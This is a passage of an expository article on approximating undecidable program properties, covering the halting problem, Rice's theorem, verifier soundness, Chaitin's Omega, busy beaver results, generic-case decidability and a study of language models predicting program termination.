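# Approximating undecidable program properties: bounded-precision estimation in place of exact verification

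## Undecidable properties and what it would mean to approximate them

In computability theory, a question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no. Many questions about the behaviour of computer programs are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, whether it computes the same thing as another program, or whether it will ever print a customer's password. Programmers still check software, often with good results, by settling for less than a correct answer in every case. They cap the running time, accept an occasional "don't know", or estimate how often a fault will occur.

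The point of such checking is to learn what a program will do before running it. In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Unix command `rm -rf ~`, which deletes everything in the user's home directory. It is better to learn this from the manual than by running the command. They also cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, and a bug in Amazon's database service DynamoDB that design reviews, code reviews and testing all missed.

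### Programs as Turing machines

Proving that no algorithm can do something requires an exact definition of an algorithm. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, provided one by describing an imaginary machine, which he used to define the computable numbers (roughly, those whose digits a machine can write out). A Turing machine works on an endless paper tape divided into squares, each of which holds a symbol or a blank. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing argued that a person calculating with pencil and paper can do nothing more than this, because human memory is limited.

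A Turing machine is a finite table of instructions. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, writes each row as four items: the state, the symbol read, the operation, and the next state. Because the table is finite, one can encode it as a string of letters or a single whole number and put it on another machine's tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and reproduces that machine's output. Programs can therefore take other programs as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. Ordinary programming languages, given unlimited memory, can compute exactly what Turing machines can, so results about the machines also apply to software.

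### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual modern proof that no algorithm solves it. If a procedure H always gave the correct answer, we could use it to build a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and checks whether p halts when given its own text. If p would halt, q loops forever; otherwise q stops at once. When q runs on its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

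Textbooks usually give Turing a little too much credit for proving the halting problem undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in his paper and that he designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 book. Turing proved that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether it "ever prints a given symbol". Lucas shows that this printing problem and the halting problem are equally hard, because each converts into the other. Rewriting a machine so that it halts on printing the symbol and otherwise runs forever turns a question about printing into one about halting. Rewriting it to print the symbol only when it halts does the reverse.

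Although the halting problem is undecidable, it is *semi-decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can eventually confirm that a program halts if it does, but may run forever if it doesn't. The algorithm runs the program and answers yes if it stops. While the program is still running, no amount of waiting can establish in general that it will never stop.

### Rice's theorem

A *semantic property* depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. Computing factorials is a semantic property, but containing the word "while" is not. Whether a program has a semantic property can depend on details that are easy to overlook. Bernardi and colleagues compare two almost identical definitions of the factorial, one in OCaml and one in Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell version correctly returns 265252859812191058636308480000000. The OCaml version returns 458793068007522304,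 because ordinary integers in OCaml have a fixed size and overflow.

Rice's theorem states that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, including halting. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) for the sets of numbers that programs can list. The version in common use concerns the functions that programs compute.

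Take as an example the property "on some input, the program outputs a forbidden string", where the string might be a password. Suppose a checker F could decide this for every program. Then F would also solve the halting problem, as follows. Given any program a and any input i, write a new program t that does two things, whatever its own input:

1. It runs a on i and throws away anything a outputs.
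2. It outputs the forbidden string.

The program t outputs the string if a halts on i and outputs nothing if a runs forever, because it then never reaches the second step. Applying F to the text of t would therefore determine whether a halts on i, without running t. But no procedure solves the halting problem, so F cannot exist.

The same argument works for any other semantic property if the second step becomes "run b on t's own input", where b is some program that has the property. If a halts on i, t computes the same function as b and so has the property. Otherwise, t never halts on any input. If programs that never halt lack the property, a checker for the property would again decide halting. If they have it, the argument applies to the opposite property instead, and a checker for one property is also a checker for the other.

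### What the theorem assumes

Rice's theorem rests on three assumptions that a practical checker need not meet. It therefore does not prove that software checking is hopeless, although people often cite it as proof and some extend the argument to artificial intelligence.

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must work for all programs. For any one program, the question has a correct answer, and people often find it. Rice added, immediately after stating the result in words, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The Alignment Forum's explainer *Rice's Theorem* similarly notes that a procedure may establish that a large class of programs is free of bugs and still fail on programs outside the class. The proof above needs a checker that can handle t for any program a, however unusual.

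It also puts no limit on how long a program may run or on how many inputs it may receive. Rice proved that the result holds even for programs that halt on every input, when the question is about the set of values they produce. A small change to t shows why. On input n, let t run a on i for n steps, then output the forbidden string if a has halted by then and "ok" if it has not. This version of t always halts, but it outputs the forbidden string on some input exactly if a halts on i, so deciding whether the string ever appears is as hard as before. If both the number of inputs and the number of steps were capped, one could in principle decide the question by running every case.

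A decision procedure must give an exact yes or no every time. A checker that may run forever when the answer is no can still search for a program that outputs a forbidden string. It runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If the string ever appears, this search will find it. The search can therefore confirm that a program is dangerous, but it can never confirm that a program is safe, which is usually the more useful verdict.

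Rice's theorem covers questions about what a program computes, not how it runs. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, give the example of whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. This is decidable, because one can run the machine for seven steps and check. Two programs can compute the same function while one takes six steps and the other six million, so the answer depends on the machine rather than the function. A question outside the theorem can still be undecidable. One example is whether a machine fails to halt on some input. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's version of the theorem does not directly cover this question, because they state it for the set of inputs that a machine accepts, and two machines can accept the same inputs while only one of them halts on the rest.

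### Sound and complete verifiers

Since no verifier can be right about everything, we need terms for how it can fall short. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as an algorithm that takes a program and an assertion about it, always stops, and returns either "true" or "don't know". The verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and *complete* if it certifies every program that has it.

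A verifier that returns "not certified" for every program is sound, because it never certifies a bad one, but it is useless. Cousot and colleagues class it as "vacuously sound". A verifier that certifies every program is complete but just as useless. We want a verifier that is both sound and complete, but Rice's theorem shows that none exists for any semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Oh (2026), in *AAA616*, a university course on program analysis, adds automation as a third property that can be traded away. With human help, a verifier can use a proof that the algorithm would not have found.

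Cousot and colleagues prove that there is no best sound verifier. If a sound verifier fails to certify some harmless program Q, adding the rule "if the program is exactly Q, certify it" improves it slightly and keeps it sound. One can repeat this forever without reaching a complete verifier. Every sound verifier misses infinitely many harmless programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding a list of them would make it complete, which Rice's theorem rules out.

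The same paper shows that computing a number can be no easier than deciding a yes-or-no property, even when a proposed number is easy to check. For any fixed n, it is simple to check whether a program halts on input 0 within n steps. But an algorithm that always returned the smallest such n, or reported that there is none, would decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

### Six ways of asking for less

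Each of the following relaxations drops some part of what Rice's theorem assumes, and each has a price.

| Relaxation | An example of the new question | What one gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a number instead of deciding | What is the probability that a program with randomly chosen code outputs the string? | The exact answer and, for some numbers, any knowledge of how far off the estimate is |
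| Be right about most programs | Does this program output the string, where a small share of wrong verdicts is acceptable? | Knowing which verdicts are wrong |
| Bound time, memory and precision | Does the program output the string within a million steps? | Any verdict on what happens beyond the bound |
| Allow a tolerance | Can a numerical output exceed 100, where either answer will do if the maximum is close to 100? | A definite answer in borderline cases |
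| Accept one-sided bounds | Is the string in a set that contains every possible output, and perhaps some impossible ones? | Certificates for some harmless programs |
| Estimate a frequency over inputs | On what share of typical inputs does the program output the string? | Guarantees about any particular input |

### The claim of arbitrary precision

*The Wabi-Sabi of Static Analysis*, a blog post from GrammaTech, which makes tools for finding bugs in code, proves that no tool can perfectly predict one common kind of crash. It then argues that nothing seems to prevent an approximation "as accurate as you please", so long as the tool may sometimes be wrong. The proof that no verifier is best partly supports this, since a better tool can always be built. But the better tool may handle only one more program and still miss infinitely many. The post also does not define accuracy, and a tool's error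 rate depends on which programs one counts and how much weight each of them gets.

A more ambitious version of the claim is that undecidable properties can be approximated to arbitrary precision within physical resource bounds. As stated, this is too vague to be true or false. Precision requires a measure of distance between the estimate and the truth, but an answer to a yes-or-no question is either right or wrong. Making the claim definite requires replacing the property with a quantity, such as a probability or a maximum, and that quantity has to be the one people originally cared about.

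Even for a suitable quantity, "arbitrary precision" and "bounded resources" are in tension. Arbitrary precision means that for every error ε, however small, some computation gets within ε of the true value, but a smaller ε may require a different and much longer computation. A physical bound limits the time and memory available for every estimate, however small its ε. Suppose that halving the error doubles the work. Then a thousand times more computing shrinks the error by a factor of about a thousand. If halving the error squares the work instead, a job that starts at a thousand steps needs a million after one halving and a trillion after two, and it soon exceeds the bound. So whether the claim holds for a given quantity depends on how fast the work grows as ε shrinks and on whether anyone can calculate in advance how much work a given ε will take.

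## Approximation with and without a known error bound

Anyone who relies on an estimate needs an *error bound*, a stated maximum for the distance between the estimate and the true value. For a quantity such as √2, the calculation itself provides the bound. For many quantities that describe programs, an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the true value, but no algorithm can calculate how far off they still are.

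### Three grades of approximation

A number is *computable*, or can be approximated to arbitrary precision, if some program, given any n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. The square root of 2 is computable, for example. It lies between 1 and 2, and since the square of the midpoint, 1.5, is 2.25, which is too large, it lies between 1 and 1.5. Testing the midpoint halves the interval each time, so after n tests the error is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and we know in advance how many tests a given precision takes.

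This advance knowledge is called a *modulus of convergence*. *Nearly Computable Numbers with Additional Properties* (Hertling and Janicki, 2026) defines a modulus as a function that gives, for each n, a place in the sequence of estimates from which every estimate is within 2⁻ⁿ of the limit. Every convergent sequence has a modulus, but there may be no algorithm that computes one. A number is computable exactly when a program can generate estimates for it that have a computable modulus.

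A number is *approximable from below* if a program can generate estimates that never decrease and converge to it. Every estimate is a lower bound, but the estimates alone don't show how far below the number they are. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is instead approximable from above. *Kolmogorov Complexity Theory over the Reals* (Ziegler and Koolen, 2008) lists it as a standard example of a function that is uncomputable but approximable from above. The length of any program that prints the text is an upper bound, but a shorter program that is still running may eventually print it too. A number that is approximable from both sides is computable, because one can run both approximations until the gap between them is small enough.

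The weakest grade is *approximable in the limit*. The estimates converge, but they may move in either direction, so none of them is a guaranteed bound. An example is the property "prints the word *ready* exactly once", with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. A procedure can run the program and guess 0 at the start, 1 after the first *ready*, and 0 again after the second. It changes its guess at most twice, so it is eventually right for every program. But until the second *ready* appears, there is no general way to rule out another change.

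### Approximating a yes-or-no answer decides it

Suppose a semantic property is coded as 1 for programs that have it and 0 for programs that don't. If an algorithm could estimate this value for every program with an error below 1/2, rounding the estimate would give the exact value. The property would then be decidable, which Rice's theorem rules out unless all programs have the property or none do. Always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of exactly 1/2, but it gives no information about the program.

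Like Rice's theorem, this rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. For any one program, the true value is either 0 or 1, and both are computable numbers.

Although a halting probability can take any value between 0 and 1, no algorithm can estimate it with an error of less than 1/4 for every program. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, use a simple program that shows this. The program flips a fair coin. On heads, it halts. On tails, it runs some ordinary program M and halts only if M halts. It therefore halts with probability 1 if M halts and with probability 1/2 if M runs forever. An estimate with an error of less than 1/4 would be above 3/4 in the first case and below 3/4 in the second, so it would decide whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every M.

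Repeating the experiment does not help. In a thousand runs, about 500 stop at once and the rest enter M. To calculate the share of runs that halt, one has to know whether the others ever stop, which is the halting problem again.

### Estimates that converge without an error bound

A single fixed number can also have computable estimates but no computable error bound. Ernst Specker gave the first example in 1949. One version of his idea encodes the halting problem in a number's decimal digits. The nth digit after the decimal point is 4 if the nth program in an ordered list of all programs halts, and 3 if it does not.

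The estimate at stage m comes from running the first m programs for m steps each, then writing 4 for those that have halted and 3 everywhere else. The estimates never fall, because a digit can only change from 3 to 4, and they never exceed 0.444…, so they converge. The true number is at least 0.4333… if the first program halts and at most 0.3444… if it does not, so an estimate with an error below 0.04 would show whether the first program halts. An error below 0.004 would also show whether the second program halts, and so on. A computable modulus would therefore solve the halting problem, so this sequence has none. Mathematicians call a computable, increasing, bounded sequence of fractions with an uncomputable limit a *Specker sequence*.

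Such estimates can be very accurate and still be of little use. Hölzl and Janicki (2023), in *Benign approximations and non-speedability*, study numbers for which the nth estimate is within 2⁻ⁿ of the limit for infinitely many n. Some of these numbers are uncomputable, and for those no algorithm can list infinitely many such n, because the list would supply the missing error bound.

The best-known number of this kind is Chaitin's constant, Ω. It is the probability that a machine able to run any program eventually halts when a coin flip supplies each bit of its program as the machine reads it. The machine must recognise where a program ends without an end marker, so no complete program is the beginning of another. A particular program of k bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt. Its value depends on the machine.

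Chaitin's book *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* describes how to approximate Ω from below. The Nth estimate comes from running every program of up to N bits for N seconds and adding 1/2ᵏ for each k-bit program that halts. The estimates approach Ω, but "you can never know how close you are", because the first n bits of Ω would settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. Given those bits, one could run all programs in parallel until the total for those that have halted is at least the number the bits spell out. Any program of up to n bits still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total past what those bits allow.

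More computing helps very little. Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, reports that this is true even when one skips ahead in the sequence by a computable rule, such as jumping from the nth estimate to the 2ⁿth. For each such rule, there is a fixed limit on the factor by which one jump can shrink the error, however large n is.

An error bound can still come from a proof about a particular machine. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu calculated the first 64 bits of one version of Ω exactly. They ran all programs of up to 84 bits for up to 100 instructions each and proved that those still running would never halt. About 3.2 million programs halted. This list alone did not fix any bits of Ω, because longer programs could together add enough to change even the early bits, so they also proved that all longer programs together contribute less than 2⁻⁶⁸.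 After allowing for carries in the addition, this left 64 certain bits. They call the method "essentially non-scalable", because proving that programs never halt gets harder as the programs get longer. They also cite Chaitin's theorem that the standard axioms of set theory, if they prove no false statements of arithmetic, can determine only finitely many bits of Ω.

Barmpalias considers the probability that a universal machine gives an answer on every input when it can consult an endless tape of coin flips as it computes. No computable sequence of estimates converges to this probability, with or without a known error bound.

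### Why a long stable run proves nothing

Estimates that have stayed the same for a very long time may still change, even for a small Turing machine. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows that a machine with five states and two symbols, if it halts when started on a blank tape, does so after at most 47,176,870 steps. With halting coded as 1, an observer of the longest-running such machine would get the estimate 0 more than 47 million times in a row, although the true value is 1.

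Any five-state machine that runs for more than 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape will never halt. Blanchard and colleagues proved this by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the software Coq checked their proof. The theorem provides an error bound that we could not get from a long run of zeros alone.

Nobody has such a theorem for six states. A six-state machine's table has only twelve entries, but according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, one such machine found in June 2025 halts only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 stands for a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. That number is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

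No computable function of the number of states can bound these running times. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running each machine for that long and checking whether it had halted. The time needed to compute bits of Ω has no computable bound for the same reason. *The Limits of Mathematics*, a course by Chaitin, explains that getting the first n bits right takes roughly as long as the longest-running halting program of about n bits.

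A proof can show that a program never halts, even though running the program cannot. For example, one can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and halts if it finds one. However long it ran without halting, it might still find a counterexample later. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI models to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis, which implies that the program will never halt.

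### How hard it is to bound an expected outcome

People often want to know the average result of a program that makes random choices. Kaminski and Katoen define the *expected outcome* E of such a program as the sum, over all runs that halt, of the run's probability times its output. Outputs cannot be negative, and runs that never halt count as zero. Kaminski and Katoen then classify how hard it is to compare E with a given fraction q.

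Their scale is the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts questions by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses one must put in front of a condition that an algorithm can check:

- A Σ₁ question has the form "is there a y such that…?". These are the semi-decidable questions, because an algorithm can try every y in turn. The halting problem is one, with y as the number of steps.
- A Σ₂ question has the form "is there an x such that for every y…?". Trying every x no longer works, since checking even one x may take forever. An imaginary device that solved the halting problem would let us confirm a yes, but in general not a no.
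- A Π₂ question has the form "for every x, is there a y such that…?". An example is whether a program halts on every input. With the same device, we could confirm a no, but in general not a yes.

Kaminski and Katoen prove that each question in the table is *complete* for its level, meaning it is as hard as any question at that level.

| Question | What one would have to establish | Level |
|---|---|---|
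| Is E greater than q? | At some number of steps, the sum so far exceeds q | Σ₁ |
| Is E less than q? | For some margin, the sum stays below q by that margin at every number of steps | Σ₂ |
| Is E equal to q? | The sum never exceeds q, and for every margin it eventually comes that close to q | Π₂ |
| Does the program halt with probability 1? | For every margin, the share of halted runs eventually comes that close to 1 | Π₂ |

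An algorithm can therefore list every lower bound on E, but no algorithm can list every upper bound. Expected outcomes can be approximated from below but are not computable in general. *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost–Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2014), an earlier version of the work, concludes that, in general, one cannot approximate an expected outcome from both sides with arbitrary precision.

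The coin-flip program already shows that upper bounds are a problem, since confirming that its expected outcome is below 3/4 would confirm that M never halts. To show that they are harder still, Kaminski and Katoen take any ordinary program Q and build a random program around it:

1. Flip coins to choose two whole numbers, i and k, starting from 0. Each particular i has probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, and likewise for k.
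2. Run Q on the ith possible input for k steps.
3. If Q halts after exactly k steps, output 2ᵏ⁺¹. Otherwise, output 0.

The size of the output cancels the small probability of choosing the right k, so each input i on which Q halts adds 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ to the expected outcome, however long Q takes. The total is 1 if Q halts on every input and less than 1 otherwise. Confirming that the total is less than 1 would therefore confirm that Q runs forever on some input, which is a Σ₂ question.

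This program halts with probability 1, but its average outcome can't be reliably estimated by running trials. Suppose Q takes a million steps to halt on the first input. Half of the maximum expected outcome then depends on a choice of i and k that has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰², so no realistic number of trials would produce it.

### When an expected output is computable

Suppose that every run of a program on a given input stops within a known number of steps, T. A run can flip at most T coins, so there are at most 2ᵀ different runs. Carrying out all of them, multiplying each output by the probability of its run, and adding up the results gives the expected output exactly. This is possible because the time limit makes Kaminski and Katoen's infinite sum finite. But if T is 100, there may be more than 10³⁰ runs, so people usually estimate such averages by sampling.

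We need to know the range of outputs when the input is also random and there are infinitely many possible inputs. Suppose all outputs lie between 0 and 100 and we can calculate the probability of each input. We can then find a finite set of inputs with a total probability of at least 0.999 and calculate their contribution exactly. The remaining inputs can add at most 0.1 to the average. Including more inputs lowers this bound.

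If the range of outputs is known, no time limit is needed. It is enough to know that the program halts with probability 1. One can follow all the branches until those that have halted have a total probability of 0.999, which must happen eventually. The other branches can again add at most 0.1. Neither a known range nor halting with probability 1 is enough alone. The coin-flip program only outputs 1, but we may not know whether its tails branch halts. The program built around Q halts with probability 1, but its outputs have no upper limit.

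The average is computable because there is a bound on how much the runs not yet seen can contribute. Calude and colleagues needed the same kind of bound to compute 64 bits of Ω, and had to prove it for one particular machine. No algorithm can check for every program whether it halts with probability 1, but a programmer can guarantee that a program does by building in a time limit.

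## Procedures that are right about most programs

A procedure that gives yes-or-no answers can be right about nearly all programs, even though each answer is either right or wrong. We can ask whether the share of programs it gets wrong can be made as small as we like. The answer depends heavily on how one counts programs.

The usual method is to take all programs of size n, find the share that the procedure answers correctly, and let n grow. If the share tends to 1, the procedure is right about *almost all* programs. Only the limit matters, because a finite list of answers can correct any procedure for all programs up to a given size.

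A procedure can fall short by not answering or by answering wrongly. A question is *generically decidable* if some algorithm answers it for almost all programs and is never wrong, though it may run forever on the rest. It is *coarsely decidable* if some algorithm always answers and is right about almost all programs. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, note that neither property implies the other. With the first kind of algorithm, there may be no point at which we can safely stop waiting and guess, and the second kind doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong.

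### Machines that fall off their tape

For one common kind of Turing machine, halting is decidable in both senses. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider machines whose tape has a left end and is infinite to the right. Each machine starts on the leftmost square, with a 0 on every square, and has n ordinary states and a separate halt state. For each of the 2n combinations of state and symbol, its table gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Each entry can be filled in 4(n+1) ways, so there are (4(n+1))²ⁿ machines. If the head moves left from the leftmost square, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without officially halting.

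The algorithm runs the machine until it halts, falls off, or enters a state it has been in before. One of these must happen within n steps, because there are only n ordinary states. If the machine halts, the answer is yes. If it falls off, the answer is no. If it repeats a state, the algorithm gives up. It is never wrong, so what remains is to show that it rarely gives up:

1. Fix a number of steps, k, and let n grow. With many states to choose from, a random table entry almost always leads to a state that the machine has not used yet. Almost all machines therefore get through k steps without repeating a state or halting.
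2. Each time the machine enters a new state, the table entry it reads is one it has never used. Half of all such entries move the head left and half move it right, so the head follows a random walk.
3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind eventually returns to its starting point with probability 1. On a tape with a left end, it therefore falls off with probability 1. Half of all machines fall off at the first step, and about 92 per cent of random walks do so within 100 steps.
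4. Choose k large enough that the walk almost certainly falls off within k steps, then choose n large enough that almost no machine repeats a state in that time.

The typical machine falls off the tape before doing anything interesting. This doesn't count as halting, so almost no machines halt, and an algorithm that always answered "no" would also be right about almost all of them. If it did count, an algorithm that always answered "yes" would be right about almost all of them instead.

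By the same argument, the undecided share shrinks slowly as the number of states grows. A random machine with n states usually repeats a state after roughly √n steps, and the share of walks still on the tape after k steps falls in proportion to 1/√k. The algorithm therefore leaves about 8 per cent of machines undecided at 10,000 states, and this share falls to 1 per cent only at about 45 million states.

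Convergence is much faster for other undecidable problems. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) discusses the Post correspondence problem, which gives a list of word pairs and asks whether some sequence of pairs spells the same text from the first words as from the second. A solution must begin with a pair in which one word is the beginning of the other, so if the list has no such pair, the answer is no. For 20 pairs of words of up to 20 letters in a two-letter alphabet, this check leaves fewer than 1 in 2,000 cases undecided.

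Hamkins and Miasnikov's argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head can't fall off. They left open whether the theorem holds in that case, and Bienvenu and colleagues described the question as still open in 2015. Even on such a tape, about 13.5 per cent (1/e²) of large machines have no table entry leading to the halt state, so they obviously never halt.

Work on the busy beaver problem gives some evidence about small machines with two-way tapes. Blanchard and colleagues needed individual proofs for 13 of their 181,385,789 five-state machines, and general-purpose algorithms handled the rest. In 2025, after roughly 2,000 individual proofs, about 1,214 of some 33 billion six-state machines remained unsolved, or about 1 in 27 million. One of them, Antihydra, halts only if a certain simple sequence of numbers ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even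 ones. These results do not show what happens as the number of states grows.

### Results that come from the encoding

*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) calls the one-way tape an example of "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that a theorem holds for a reason unrelated to what we wanted to know. Syntax errors are another example. Almost every long string of characters fails to compile as C++, so if such strings count as non-halting programs, a checker can be right about almost all strings by testing whether they compile. Almost all long programs that do compile contain comments, which don't affect what the program does.

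Valmari also describes SpaciousC++, an invented language based on an idea in Nancy Lynch's work from 1974. A program runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. The language can still express any C++ program, with spaces added, but almost every program in it halts immediately.

The same trick works on any undecidable set of numbers. *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (2016) shows how to encode the set in the powers of 2. An algorithm can then answer "no" for every other number and give no answer for the powers of 2, which make up a vanishing share of all numbers. It is right about almost all numbers, but deciding the original set is as hard as before.

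### Languages that do not waste space

Bienvenu and colleagues exclude such tricks by considering only *optimal machines*, which run strings of bits as programs. On an optimal machine, the shortest program for any text is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. SpaciousC++ is not optimal because it doubles the length of every useful program.

On an optimal machine, no algorithm correctly decides halting for almost all programs. If wrong and missing answers both count as failures, each algorithm's failure rate on programs of up to n bits stays above some positive constant once n is large enough. The proof uses H, the number of these programs that halt. Given n and H, one could run all the programs until H of them had halted, then find a text that none of them had printed. The shortest program for that text has more than n bits, so describing H must take about n bits.

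Suppose that an algorithm fails on only about a 2⁻ᵈ fraction of these programs. One could wait until it had answered for all but that fraction, then count its yes answers. The count would differ from H by about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and correcting it would take only about n − d more bits, plus a few to specify d. If d is large, that is too few bits to describe H. Allowing the algorithm to use randomness does not help.

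An algorithm that always answers can still be accurate at some sizes. As n grows, the share of programs of up to n bits that halt keeps returning to some highest level. Given a number r slightly below that level, the algorithm runs all programs of up to n bits until a share r has halted, then declares that the others never will. With r close enough to that level, the share of wrong answers is as small as we like at infinitely many sizes. But the share of halting programs never settles to a limit, so the method fails at other sizes, and the proof does not provide a way to find r.

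| Setting | Always answers, sometimes wrong | Never wrong, sometimes without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-way tape, Hamkins and Miasnikov | The share of wrong answers tends to 0 | The undecided share tends to 0 |
| Optimal machines, Bienvenu and colleagues | The share of wrong answers stays above a positive constant at large sizes, but can be as small as we like at infinitely many sizes | The undecided share stays above a positive constant at large sizes; whether it can be as small as we like at infinitely many sizes depends on the machine |
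| C++ without comments, counting pairs of program and input, Valmari | The share of wrong answers exceeds one fixed constant, the same for all checkers, at infinitely many sizes | A checker that may reply "don't know" does so for a positive share of halting pairs and of non-halting pairs at all large sizes |

These results rule out arbitrary precision over programs in such languages, but the constants can be tiny. For a given checker, Valmari constructs a program P that reads its input as a guess at how many halting program-input pairs of a certain size the checker leaves undecided. P adds the guess to the number of halting pairs that the checker recognises, runs all pairs of that size until that many have halted, and then halts. P and its input form one of these pairs. If the guess were right, P could halt only after its own simulated run had halted, which is impossible. The true number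 must therefore be larger than any guess that fits in the input. If P is 1,000 bytes long, this guarantees only that the undecided share is at least about 10⁻²⁴¹¹. The actual share may be much larger, but the theorem does not show that a checker would often fail in practice.

### Do most programs stop quickly or never halt?

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, prove that for any k one can compute a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability of less than 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. This may be a less practical way around the halting problem than it sounds, because "probability" has an unusual meaning here. They choose both a program and a running time at random, and they assume a computable distribution over running times.

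Any such distribution gives very late times little weight, so we can choose T to make the total probability of all later times less than 2⁻ᵏ. This bound holds whatever the program does, even if we know that it will halt at step T + 1. With one of Calude and Stay's distributions, T need only be k plus a constant, so each further step of waiting halves the bound.

Calude and Stay also prove that an N-bit program still running after about 2²ᴺ steps can halt only at rare, unusually compressible times. This is because running the program and counting its steps is a short description of the time at which it halts, and most late times have no description that short. The program could still halt, since it needs only one such time. Waiting that long is also impractical, as Calude and Stay acknowledge. One of their examples is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which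 states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program has 3,484 bits, so its threshold is more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ steps.

Bienvenu and colleagues instead count programs. They ask how long one must wait until at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of programs are still running but will eventually halt. The wait is roughly the longest running time of any halting k-bit program. That running time has no computable bound, so no formula gives the wait needed for a given accuracy.

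### Programs that people write

Nobody picks programs by choosing random strings. Programmers write them for a purpose, and training produces some neural networks far more often than others. Gilman and colleagues show that the definition of "almost all" works just as well with a non-uniform probability distribution over inputs. A checker's success rate then describes programs from that distribution, and we need to know whether the program at hand comes from it. (How often one fixed program misbehaves over its inputs is a separate question.)

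Success rates can be high on programs that people have collected. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether each of 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition terminates on all inputs. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for terminating programs and 0.97 for non-terminating ones, where 1 is perfect.

In the competition's scoring, a correct "terminates" earns 2 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32, so a checker does better to abstain when unsure. When Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers per program and accepted only unanimous verdicts, the score of the model Qwen3-32B rose from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 scored 3,520, behind only the competition's winning tool, and abstained on 3 per cent of programs. Unlike a sound verifier, it could still give the same wrong answer all ten times. When GPT-5 correctly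 reported that a program could run forever, it produced a valid proof only 41 per cent of the time.

These figures may not carry over to other programs. The models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in multithreaded programs. Sultan and colleagues also did not test programs rewritten to fool the models.

An attacker who can copy a checker's algorithm can write a program on which it fails, using the construction in the usual proof that halting is undecidable. Valmari points out that no program is hard for every checker, so another checker might handle this one. But the first checker still fails on it, however well it does on the programs people usually write. Cryptographers also choose hard instances of a problem, but for defence, because these make good keys, as Gilman and colleagues note.

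## Limits on time, memory and precision

The undecidable questions discussed so far all involve something unlimited, such as running time, memory or input length. Real computers have finite memory, and people can wait only a limited time for a result. Under such limits, a question can in principle be decided by trying every case, but there are often far too many cases for any physical computer to check.

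### Machines with finite memory

A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible configurations. If those bits include everything that affects what the machine does next, such as its place in the program, and it receives no input while it runs, then each configuration determines the next. A machine still running after 2ᵐ steps must have repeated a configuration, so it will loop forever. Running it for 2ᵐ steps therefore shows whether it halts. This doesn't contradict the undecidability of the halting problem, which concerns machines with unlimited tape.

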